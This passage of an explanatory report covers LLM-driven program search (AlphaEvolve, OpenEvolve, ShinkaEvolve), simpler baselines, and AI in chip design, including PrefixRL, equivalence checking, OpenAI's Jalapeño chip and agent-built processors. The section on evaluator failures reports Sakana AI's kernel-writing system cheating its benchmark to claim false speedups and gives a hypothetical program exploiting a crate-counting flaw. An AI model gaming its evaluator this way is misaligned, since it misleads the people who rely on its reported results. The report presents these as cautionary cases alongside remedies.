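An invented example shows how the loop works. A warehouse packs parcels into crates that hold 10 kg each. Parcels arrive one at a time, and each goes into an open crate with enough room, or into a new crate if there is none. The fixed code takes care of all that. The part that may change is a function that gives each suitable crate a priority, and the parcel goes into the crate with the highest one (the oldest crate, if there is a tie). The evaluator runs the program on three sequences of parcels and counts the crates:

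```
Sequence 1:  5, 7, 3, 5
Sequence 2:  6, 5, 3, 4, 2
Sequence 3:  4, 8, 2, 6
```

Each sequence adds up to 20 kg, so no valid program can use fewer than six crates in total. In the code below, `room` is the free space in a crate before the parcel goes in.

| Generation | Function | Crate it prefers | Crates used (sequences 1, 2, 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `return 0` | The oldest | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
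| 1 | `return -room` | The fullest | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
| 2 | `return room` | The emptiest | 3, 2, 3 | 8 |
| 3 | `return 100 if parcel == room else room` | An exact fit, otherwise the emptiest | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |

In sequence 1, the starting rule puts the 3 kg parcel on top of the first 5 kg one, which leaves no space for the last parcel. The first edit fixes this by putting the 3 kg parcel with the 7 kg one. But in sequence 2, the edited rule puts the 3 kg parcel with the 6 kg one and leaves a 1 kg gap that no parcel fits.

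The second edit reverses the rule, and the total gets worse. The database still keeps this program because it is the only one so far that handles sequence 2 in two crates. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded it. In the third generation, the prompt shows both rules with their scores for each sequence, and the model combines them. Novikov and colleagues similarly found that, on real problems, scoring programs on several measures often improved the result even on the one measure they cared about. This may be because programs that do well on different measures give the model more varied examples.

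### What each part contributes

Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time, a method called ablation. They used two mathematical problems, which were multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They tested evolution and context on both problems, and the other parts only on the matrix problem.

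| Part removed | What ran instead | What the worse result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The model got the same starting program every time | Building on earlier programs beats starting afresh |
| Context | Prompts without explicit background on the problem | Part of the success comes from what people tell the model |
| Prompt evolution | No instructions written by the model | The model can improve on human instructions |
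| Larger model | A single small model | The search gets better as the language model does |
| Full-file evolution | Only one function could change | Useful changes are spread across the program |

They report that each part made a significant difference, but they show the results only as curves averaged over three runs, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. The evolution test also uses a rather weak baseline, a model that never sees an earlier attempt. Beating it doesn't show that an elaborate database is better than picking earlier programs at random.

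Prompt evolution is the part closest to self-modification. In an extra step, the language model writes instructions and context for later prompts. A second database stores these, and they evolve alongside the solutions, presumably scored by the programs they lead to. In the crate example, an evolved instruction might be to look for parcels that fill a crate exactly.

Prompt evolution is a borderline case under the definition used so far, because a prompt is neither code nor weights but steers a language model much as code steers an ordinary program. The changed prompt also helps to produce the next change. But the loop, the database's rules, the model's weights and the evaluator all stay the same, so prompt evolution can at most get better suggestions out of the same model.

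AlphaEvolve is a fixed solver that produces programs as solutions, except that its prompts can change and it has been used on the training code for Gemini, the language model it uses.

### A general model on a narrow task

AlphaEvolve's task is narrow because the evaluator sets the goal and markers in the code limit what can be changed. But it searches using Gemini, a general model that can also translate a letter or explain a poem, whereas AlphaChip's policy can only place blocks.

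A language model can suggest changes without anyone listing the possible moves in advance. Simulated annealing can swap two chips because a programmer wrote a swap move, whereas a language model can draw on anything it learned from its training data, including methods from other fields. In one matrix run, the best program had gone through 15 edits, which changed the optimiser, the starting values, the error formula and the ranges of the settings. Unlike AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve also benefits when general models improve, without any change to its loop.

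The drawback is that people can't foresee everything the model might try. Some of its programs may score highly without doing the job, so the method depends more on the evaluator than annealing does.

### When the evaluator fails

An evaluator can be too slow. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, but a run can involve thousands of candidates, so users need a large cluster or a quick way to reject bad programs. AlphaEvolve can start with easy tests and run the slow ones only on programs that pass.

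Noise is harder to notice, because the search selects lucky candidates as well as good ones. Suppose 50 candidates would each answer 40% of questions correctly in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 100 questions. Chance moves a typical score by about 5 points, so the highest of the 50 scores will be about 51%.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, encountered this problem when they used several search methods to design scaffolds, the ordinary code that prompts a language model and handles its answers. The scaffolds had to solve mathematics competition questions, and their accuracy fell by more than 10% between the 2024 questions used for selection and the 2025 questions used for the final test. Accuracy fell by only about 5% for a plain majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts at each question.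 The vote also beat every scaffold the searches had picked. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the promising candidates on more questions before choosing, even random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers.

Some problems have no automatic score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, which rules out much of the natural sciences. A language model can grade qualities such as simplicity, but they haven't optimised AlphaEvolve for that kind of feedback. Even when a score is possible, it may take a long time to get right. Google DeepMind's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical problems took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, found that some experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before they got valid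 solutions. The mathematical problems may have taken less time because they were easier to state.

Lastly, a program can exploit a flaw in the evaluator. If the marked code in the warehouse example did the packing itself, and the evaluator counted crates without weighing them, a program could put each sequence into one crate and score three, half the minimum number physically possible.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, and the system wrote them using language models and evolutionary search. Within days, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus, because the system had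 found a way to cheat the evaluation. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that the system could find further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the test program to close many of the loopholes, apologised to readers and promised a revised paper.

One remedy is better tests, and another is to let the model change only code that can't break anything important. In Google's job scheduling, the evolved function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already determined can run the job, so a bad function wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is too small. The warehouse example has the same protection, since the fixed code checks the weights.

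### Open versions and the Berkeley study

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outsiders have mostly worked with reimplementations. OpenEvolve, from 2025, reproduces the main ideas but does not evolve its prompts. At the University of California, Berkeley, Cheng, Liu and colleagues used it on problems from computer systems research (*Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025).

One problem involved language models made up of many "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process any given word. Operators have to spread the experts evenly over their GPUs and rearrange them as demand shifts. OpenEvolve found a program that works out the arrangement five times as fast as the best earlier one. This doesn't mean that the language model itself answers five times as fast. Another problem was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. OpenEvolve's program saved roughly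 30% more than one written by human experts. In most of the case studies, the search matched or beat the best human designs within a few hours and cost between a few dollars and several tens of dollars.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues argue that their field suits the method unusually well because researchers can test a new scheduling rule on recorded workloads, and the code that must change is often short enough for a person to understand. They also surveyed 31 doctoral students, who spent about 40% of their time designing and evaluating algorithms, the two stages that the method automates. People still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the results.

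The team regards its results as a lower bound, because different students obtained them without much systematic testing. That could be optimistic, because the method relies on a simulator in most cases, and the team says that accurate simulators that take little compute to run are hard to build. A gain in a simulator may also not carry over to the real system, so it has to be checked there.

### Simpler searches at the same cost

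The Berkeley results show that a language model with a good evaluator can find better programs, but they don't show that evolution is necessary. Gideoni and colleagues tested whether it is, using two very simple methods. In random sampling, the model writes many programs independently and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a few earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

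They compared these with Sakana AI's own open system. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents it as a far more efficient alternative to AlphaEvolve that chooses parents more carefully, filters out near-duplicates and learns which language model to call. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana, and Risi works there, so they had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

Each method got $20 per problem, models from the same Gemini 2.5 family and the same prompt with few hints. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling on six. Four of the nine show the range of outcomes:

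| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

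AlphaEvolve's figures are included only for reference, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger. The last row gives a reason not to dismiss search methods entirely. The record before AlphaEvolve was 592 spheres, and none of the $20 runs came close, so a larger budget, expert knowledge or a better search must help on hard problems. Gideoni and colleagues could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

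Still, simple methods also beat evolutionary systems on most tasks in two other areas. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system made for such contests, in six.

The prompts and problem formulations that people supplied made a large difference. All three runs with ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, reached the best known result for that system, compared with one in three with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This human reformulation produced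 a gain roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Some evolutionary systems may well be better than others. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open system and reports that it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But new systems tend to do best in their own makers' tests, and comparing evolutionary systems with each other doesn't show whether a simpler search would have been enough.

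### What the edits do

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each to examine how four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, search for better code. The most common kind of edit by far was adjusting a number, like changing the 100 in the crate rule to 200. Edits that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often.

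The searches were also repetitive. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the budget went into branches that did not lead to it.

A program that scores well on one set of tests may not do well on new ones. The third-generation crate rule, for example, is perfect on the three test sequences, but for parcels of 5, 6, 3 and 5 kg it needs three crates where the first-generation rule needs two. Pelleriti and colleagues also checked for this problem in the programming contests, by running the programs with the best public scores on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs had adapted to the public tests and did worse on the private ones. On one problem,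 OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

### General release

In April 2026, *TurboEvolve* (2026), which presents another open system, could cite only published results for AlphaEvolve, because there was no public version to rerun on an equal budget. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which can run on their own machines. Google's service sends candidate programs, and the customer's machines return the scores. Outsiders can now compare AlphaEvolve with simpler searches themselves, but they still can't inspect or change its code.

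The product is more limited than the research paper might suggest. Novikov and colleagues describe a system that works on whole codebases in any programming language. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, the add-ons for coding assistants are limited to Python, and Google has tested them on only one marked piece of code at a time.

Early customers report large gains. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the throughput of a training pipeline after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs, and FM Logistic says it improved warehouse routes by 10.4%. The customers' figures appear in a product announcement that lists no failures and no comparisons with a search that uses less computation. Dmitrii Batkovich, engineering director at the software company JetBrains, says engineers there "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

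## Tuning design tools and arithmetic circuits

Besides floorplanning, chip companies use machine learning to choose the settings of their design software and to redesign the small circuits that add and multiply numbers. Software vendors have sold tools that tune these settings since the early 2020s, and NVIDIA published a reinforcement learning system for designing adders in 2022. Google and OpenAI have since put circuits proposed by language models into their own AI chips.

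### Choosing the settings

Engineers turn RTL into a layout by running a series of programs called a flow. A synthesis program translates the code into logic gates, and other programs place the gates, route the wires and check the timing. Each program has settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates or how much area to give up for speed, and the settings affect one another. For example, tighter packing shortens the wires, but packing the gates too tightly leaves no room to route them.

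A flow with 12 settings and four possible values for each has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, combinations. If one run takes 12 hours and the company can do 20 runs at a time, trying them all would take more than 1,100 years. Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest makers of chip-design software, have tools that search this space automatically, called DSO.ai and Cerebrus respectively. The tool starts a batch of runs with different settings, measures the PPA of each, and uses the results to choose the next batch. If runs at 80% density fail on timing and runs at 60% waste area, it tries values in between while varying other settings. The flow itself is the evaluator. It is very slow, but its score is much closer to the real PPA than a proxy cost is, because the wires are already in place.

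According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, such tools use data from earlier runs to guide later ones, which can reduce the number of runs a team needs to reach its PPA targets. Engineers still define the constraints, configure the flow, study the output and decide what to try next.

It is less clear how much carries over from one project to another. Old runs should help most when engineers revise a block they have already tuned, since most of the circuit stays the same. A new block or a new manufacturing process is harder. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's main obstacles that models often fail to adapt to designs or processes that differ from their training data, and that updates to the design tools cause trouble. The workshop took place in December 2024, so newer tools may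 do better. The ten authors are, as a group, enthusiastic about AI in chip design, and one works for Cadence, so the warning doesn't come from opponents.

Chen and colleagues also note that design data is scarce and mostly private. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA trains specialised models on its own RTL and engineering documents, which a software vendor can't access. Much of what a tuner learns probably stays inside the company that paid for the runs.

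In 2023 and 2024, Synopsys and Cadence announced that customers had completed hundreds of chip designs with their AI tools. These self-reported counts measure adoption. Measuring how much the learning adds would require comparing the finished chips with the same designs under an expert's settings, or settings that plain Bayesian optimisation found in the same number of runs. Outsiders can't easily publish such a comparison if, as Google says, the vendors' licences forbid it.

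A settings tuner changes a design tool's settings and its own estimate of which settings work, but its search code stays as the vendor wrote it. If it updates that estimate automatically after every run, it is one of the models that keep learning in use, although engineers still choose the targets.

### An 8-bit adder in three shapes

A settings tuner takes the circuit as given. Redesigning the circuit can save more, and adders are a good place to start because a chip contains so many.

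Carries are the difficult part of addition. In binary, 127 + 1 is 01111111 + 00000001, and the carry from the rightmost position travels through all the others before the answer, 10000000, is complete. An adder that computes the carries one at a time is small but slow.

An adder can compute two facts about each position from that position's bits alone. The position produces a carry if both bits are 1 (g), and it passes on an incoming carry if exactly one is 1 (p). A fixed rule then combines two neighbouring groups of positions. The joint group produces a carry if the upper group does, or if the lower group does and the upper group passes it on. It passes on an incoming carry if both groups do.

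A piece of circuit that applies this rule once is a node. With positions numbered 0 to 7 from the right, the adder needs the carries out of the groups 1–0, 2–0 and so on up to 7–0. It can build these groups in any order, and designs that exploit this freedom are parallel-prefix adders. Three of the possible 8-bit designs look like this:

```
Serial:       1-0, then 2-0, then 3-0, ... then 7-0

In between:   step 1   1-0  3-2  5-4  7-6
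              step 2   2-0  3-0
              step 3   4-0  5-0
              step 4   6-0  7-0

Sklansky:     step 1   1-0  3-2  5-4  7-6
              step 2   2-0  3-0  6-4  7-4
              step 3   4-0  5-0  6-0  7-0
```

| Design | Nodes | Depth (longest chain of nodes) | Most nodes that a single node feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| In between | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Sklansky | 12 | 3 | 4 |

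A search can move from one shape to another by adding or removing groups. Starting from the serial form, including 3–2 adds one node and cuts the depth from 7 to 6, because the adder can now build 3–0 from 3–2 and 1–0. Adding 5–4 and then 7–6 cuts the depth by one each time, which gives the design in the middle. From there, adding either 6–4 or 7–4 alone leaves the depth at 4, but adding both cuts it to 3, so a search that accepts only additions that immediately reduce the depth would stop at 10 nodes.

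An 8-bit adder has 21 optional groups (the ones that don't reach down to position 0), and each can be present or absent. That makes about 2 million combinations, though not all are valid circuits. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 optional groups, and the number of combinations has 588 digits.

### PrefixRL

Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained reinforcement learning agents at NVIDIA to search this space. They represented the adder as a grid, with one square for each possible group, and processed it with a convolutional network, a type built for images. Each agent added or removed a group, and the environment ensured that the result was always a legal circuit. The agents had no human-designed adders to learn from.

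Node count and depth are only proxies for area and delay. In the Sklansky form, group 3–0 feeds four other nodes, and a gate that drives four others must be larger or it will be slower. Roy and colleagues ran a synthesis program during training so that the agent learned from the area and delay of actual gates.

At equal delay, the resulting adders took up to 16.0% less area than existing designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30.2% less for 64-bit numbers. These are maximums, so the typical saving is smaller, but across the range of delays the new adders were at least as good as the old ones in both area and delay. The saving may be bigger at 64 bits because there are many more possible designs, which earlier methods could explore less thoroughly.

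In another test, agents trained with open-source synthesis tools and an open-source gate library designed adders that also performed well in an industrial library, where they had less area and delay than adders from a commercial tool. This result is more encouraging about transfer than the workshop report, but the test transferred only finished circuits and doesn't show that an agent trained on adders could design something else.

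### From adders to circuit code

PrefixRL can only arrange carry groups, whereas AlphaEvolve can change any circuit that engineers describe in code. The 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve reports that the system removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit by editing its Verilog, a hardware description language. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct. Synthesis tools independently found the same saving later in the design flow, so the finished chip probably gained little, but engineers learned of the saving earlier.

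A circuit design mentioned in Google DeepMind's May 2026 update may be more significant, but Google has published less about it. In the update, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who says the design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next TPU generation. The update doesn't specify what the circuit does or how much area, power or time it saves.

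### Proving that two circuits agree

A language model can write any code, including a smaller circuit that gives the wrong answer for a few inputs, and sample tests may miss those inputs. An 8-bit adder has 16 input bits, so a simulator can try all 65,536 combinations. But a 64-bit adder has 128 input bits, and testing every combination would take about 10²² years at a billion tests per second.

Formal equivalence checking uses a proof instead. The checker feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits and adds logic that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver for logical formulas then searches for an input that makes this logic output 1. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits agree on every input. If it finds one, it returns that input so engineers can see where the new circuit goes wrong.

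The carry out of position 2 makes a small example. The serial adder and an adder that combines positions 2 and 1 first compute it like this:

```
old   = g2 or (p2 and (g1 or (p1 and g0)))
new   = (g2 or (p2 and g1)) or (p2 and p1 and g0)
wrong = (g2 or (p2 and g1)) or (p1 and g0)
```

Multiplying out the brackets in the old formula gives the new one, so the two are always equal. The third version saves a gate by leaving out p2, which makes it faulty. The solver could show this by returning the case where g0 and p1 are 1 and everything else is 0. Position 0 then produces a carry, position 1 passes it on, and position 2 should stop it, but this circuit lets it through.

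For large circuits, the checker looks for internal points where both versions compute the same thing, then proves the sections between them equivalent one by one. Multipliers are hard to check because two different designs may have few such points in common. A rewrite that changes how many clock cycles a circuit takes also needs a more complex check, because the two results no longer arrive at the same time.

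The proof shows only that the new circuit does what the old one did, so any mistake in the original remains. It also doesn't measure speed, area or power, which engineers still get from synthesis and timing tools. Even so, it is a much stronger evaluator than the one Sakana AI's kernel-writing system exploited, because a proof over all inputs leaves a search far less room to score well with a circuit that doesn't work.

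### What Jalapeño's percentages measure

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, is designed for inference, or running models that have already been trained. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom and presented the details at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Tom's Hardware calls it probably the strongest example so far of AI-assisted design in a physical chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that engineers wrote more than half of the chip's core in XLS, an open-source system that originated at Google and translates something close to ordinary program code into Verilog. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) explains that XLS suited language models well because engineers could ask a model to analyse, change or write part of the design as code and then check the result.

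OpenAI gave five figures for the gains over human designs. BF16, FP4 and FP32 are number formats of 16, 4 and 32 bits. A dot-product block multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products, and an accumulator keeps a running total. The SIMD unit applies one operation to many numbers at once.

| Part of the chip | Reported gain | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | 56% | "PPA", with no formula |
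| FP4 dot-product block | 21% | Not stated, probably also PPA |
| FP32 accumulator | 10% | Not stated, probably also PPA |
| Matrix unit | 10% | Area |
| SIMD unit | 8% | Area |

The 56% figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware lists it as an improvement without a unit. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of the talk, describes it as a gain in PPA, but PPA covers three measures, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it combined them into one percentage.

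A later OpenAI post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026), may help explain the 56% figure from Hot Chips. It describes a multiplier redesign that used about 15% less cell area in synthesis and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Multiplying area by the number of cycles gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of the original, a reduction of 57.5%. This is close to 56%, so the Hot Chips figure could also combine area and cycles. But OpenAI doesn't say that this is the same multiplier, and the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the figure does not mean that the multiplier shrank by 56%.

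The area figures are easier to understand. The later post still gives about 10% for the matrix unit, but it gives about 13% for the vector unit, presumably the SIMD unit under another name, instead of the 8% reported at Hot Chips. OpenAI calls both newer figures team estimates and says they refer to standard-cell area, the area of the logic gates alone. The 8% may have included other parts of the unit, such as memory, but this is a guess.

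Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the savings apply to individual blocks of logic, not to the whole chip. For example, if the matrix units covered 30% of the chip, a 10% saving there would free 3% of the chip's area. Even so, according to Tom's Hardware, the savings let the team fit some circuitry into a block of the floorplan that would otherwise have been too small.

The quality of the human designs also matters. Infobae says the matrix unit was compared with a design that people had optimised. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, write that timing and power improved over the "initial blocks", which sounds more like a first version. A first version is much easier to beat, since human engineers would have improved it too. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't clarify the assumed manufacturing quality,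 voltage and temperature, all of which affect such estimates.

OpenAI says that the finished chip has proven the optimisations in silicon. This is good evidence that the circuits work, but to confirm the size of the savings, someone would also have to build or fully lay out the human-designed versions for comparison.

A weak starting point is less likely to explain the results from AMD. OpenAI's model rewrote RTL for AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved PPA by up to 14% over what OpenAI calls heavily optimised baselines. AMD verified single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU. OpenAI says the GPU work achieved about a year of progress in less than five months. These figures again combine three measures into one, and the 14% is the best case. But AMD had its own production designs to compare with, and it has adopted some of the changes.

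### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI's other headline claim, made when it announced the chip in June 2026, is that it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI (2026) believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of this kind. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) repeated the figure in August and said that AI had played a direct role in achieving it.

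The nine months cover only part of the project:

| Counted from | Counted to | Duration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL, February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Start of hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months | Shan and colleagues |
| Initial architecture, late 2024 | First chips, May 2026 | Under 20 months | Infobae |

The figures are consistent with one another, but counting from "initial design" leaves out earlier work, since ServeTheHome dates the architecture concept to late 2024. The June announcement also gives nine months as the time from design "to production", although Shan and colleagues expect volume production to build up gradually over 2027.

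In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says the old norm was roughly 18 months to two years, but he doesn't say when that period starts. If it starts with the first RTL, Jalapeño took about half the usual time. If it starts when a team is formed, Jalapeño's 16 months is only slightly faster than normal.

AI was only one of several reasons for the speed. Ho says the team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips in three dimensions. Infobae reports that Broadcom helped mainly with the physical design and manufacturing, so OpenAI's team, which averaged fewer than 100 people, did only part of the work. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention the large budget and the skill of the engineers. Nobody has built a comparable chip with the same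 team and no AI, so it is impossible to say how many months the models saved.

A revised version, already in manufacture by August, delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suspects that a gain this large points to oversights in the original design, but doesn't guess whether people or AI made them.

### Who accepts a circuit

During the work for AMD, the model itself used Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite preserved a block's behaviour and to measure the effect on PPA. OpenAI doesn't say how the model checked behaviour, but equivalence checkers do this job. The model could therefore discard failed rewrites before an engineer saw them. AMD then chose which changes to keep, putting some into a design that it has sent for manufacture and saving others for future versions.

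Jalapeño also went through conventional sign-off, the final checks before tape-out, in which standard tools confirm that signals arrive on time and don't interfere with one another. Ho told Tom's Hardware that there is "no real alternative today". Engineers guided the models throughout, and he said the models made the engineers more productive without replacing any.

People also decide when a better circuit is worth manufacturing. Ho doubts that OpenAI will run projects at this speed back to back, because the manufacturing technology won't be ready that often. He also doesn't want to tape out a chip only 2% better than the last, since a gain that small doesn't justify replacing the chips already in use.

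## AI agents that write whole processors

In 2026 two companies, Verkor and Architect Labs, reported that their AI agents had written entire processors from a specification, whereas OpenAI's model had improved individual circuits in a chip whose architecture people had designed. Each agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run design tools and act on the results. The processors work in simulation or on reprogrammable chips, but neither company has reported a manufactured one, and the performance figures come from the companies themselves.

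### From a specification to a layout

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how Verkor's agent of the same name built a small processor, VerCore. The agent worked from a 219-word document that asked for a processor with the open RISC-V instruction set and a five-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line with up to five instructions in progress at once.

| Step | What the agent does | What people supplied for VerCore |
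|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes a design proposal and reviews it | The instruction set, the type of pipeline, the connections to memory and the performance targets |
| Write | Writes the RTL for each part, along with tests for that part | The RISC-V manuals |
| Test | Runs programs on the simulated processor and compares the results with a reference | Spike, a software simulator of RISC-V processors |
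| Lay out | Runs synthesis, placement and routing | The OpenROAD tools and a model of the manufacturing process |
| Repair | Reads the error and timing reports, changes the RTL and repeats the earlier steps | The decision when to stop |

One early fault shows how the repairs work. A test program jumped to a distant instruction. By the time a pipelined processor carries out a jump, it has already fetched the instructions right after it and has to discard them. VerCore failed to discard them, and one wrote to register 5, whereas Spike's next write was to register 2. The agent found this first mismatch by comparing the two lists of writes, followed the recorded signals back to the faulty discard logic, changed the RTL and ran the tests again.

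The language models also sometimes treated Verilog like ordinary code that runs line by line, although its lines describe pieces of circuit that all work at the same time. In one case, the agent expected fewer dependent lines to give a shorter signal path, which isn't how circuits work. It recovered from such errors because the design tools measured the actual paths and reported their timing, but this used up time and computing.

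The agent can only fix what the specification lets it measure. Krishna and colleagues specified an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that requirement, the agent sometimes produced a processor much slower at branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. The 219-word specification therefore reflects a fair amount of engineering judgement, and Verkor says that experienced architects need to guide the system.

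### What Verkor's agent produced

The agent took 12 hours. VerCore's layout runs at 1.48 GHz, a little below the specified 1.6 GHz, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a common test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron.

The clock speed applies to ASAP7, a model of a 7-nanometre process that researchers built for teaching and experiments. No factory runs this process, so engineers would have to redo VerCore's physical design before manufacturing it.

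The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but Krishna and colleagues don't report starting Linux on it. The label seems overstated, because standard builds of Linux for 32-bit RISC-V use division instructions and atomic instructions, which update shared data in one uninterrupted step, and VerCore has neither.

Krishna and colleagues also believe that VerCore is the first complete, working processor that an autonomous agent has taken from specification to layout. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as an agent. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) had already reported a RISC-V processor that a program generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and outputs. That processor ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

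It's also unclear whether the agent designed VerCore or partly reproduced existing designs. Many RISC-V processors are open source, so the language models may have been trained on similar code. Verkor calls this objection "specious", but it's hard to dismiss for a five-stage processor. The agent's best version has the same slowest signal path as the original MIPS processor. Krishna and colleagues describe this as a rediscovery, but textbooks have explained the MIPS design for decades.

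Verkor's next project is less open to the objection. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) presents VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the key-value cache, where a language model stores data about the text it has processed. VerTQ shrinks this cache by a factor of 4.3. Krishna and colleagues knew of no earlier hardware version that the agent could have copied. They gave the agent the research papers, an existing software version and about a page of instructions, and it worked for 80 hours.

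The agent produced a layout at the requested clock speed of 125 MHz for a particular FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram after manufacture. A version with eight attention units, which compare each new word with the earlier text, would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process.

The reported tests of the whole system ran in simulation. The agent checked VerTQ on all 36 layers of a language model, Qwen3-4B, but with only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text because it had too few servers for more. Krishna and colleagues mention 32,000 tokens, 500 times as many, as a larger test. Compressing the cache matters most for long texts, so the full-model test did not cover the conditions in which the chip would be most useful.

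The agent also designed an encryption circuit and a floating-point adder, and added a feature to an existing network switch. For the adder, it searched through settings of the layout tools, much as the commercial tuners do, and reached 896 MHz, above its target of 800 MHz. Verkor tried the system on many tasks but published only these four, so its failure rate is unknown. People wrote much longer instructions for the switch, specifying details such as the number of adders and the size of each counter. Krishna and colleagues say human review has become "the major bottleneck".

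### Redwood and its projected advantage

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power, in August 2026. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware (the basic software that operates the chip) and kernels. The abstract calls Redwood "production-worthy", but Architect Labs hasn't sent the design for manufacture.

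The design runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, because the hardware has to run real language models and work with its software. The company says it can change the specification and have a new version checked and running within 48 hours. That speed is practical on an FPGA, but each revision of a manufactured chip also needs time in a factory.

The main claim is that Redwood delivers 3.4 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the figures behind this claim, which are for running the small language model Qwen3 0.6B. The last row of the table is speed divided by power.

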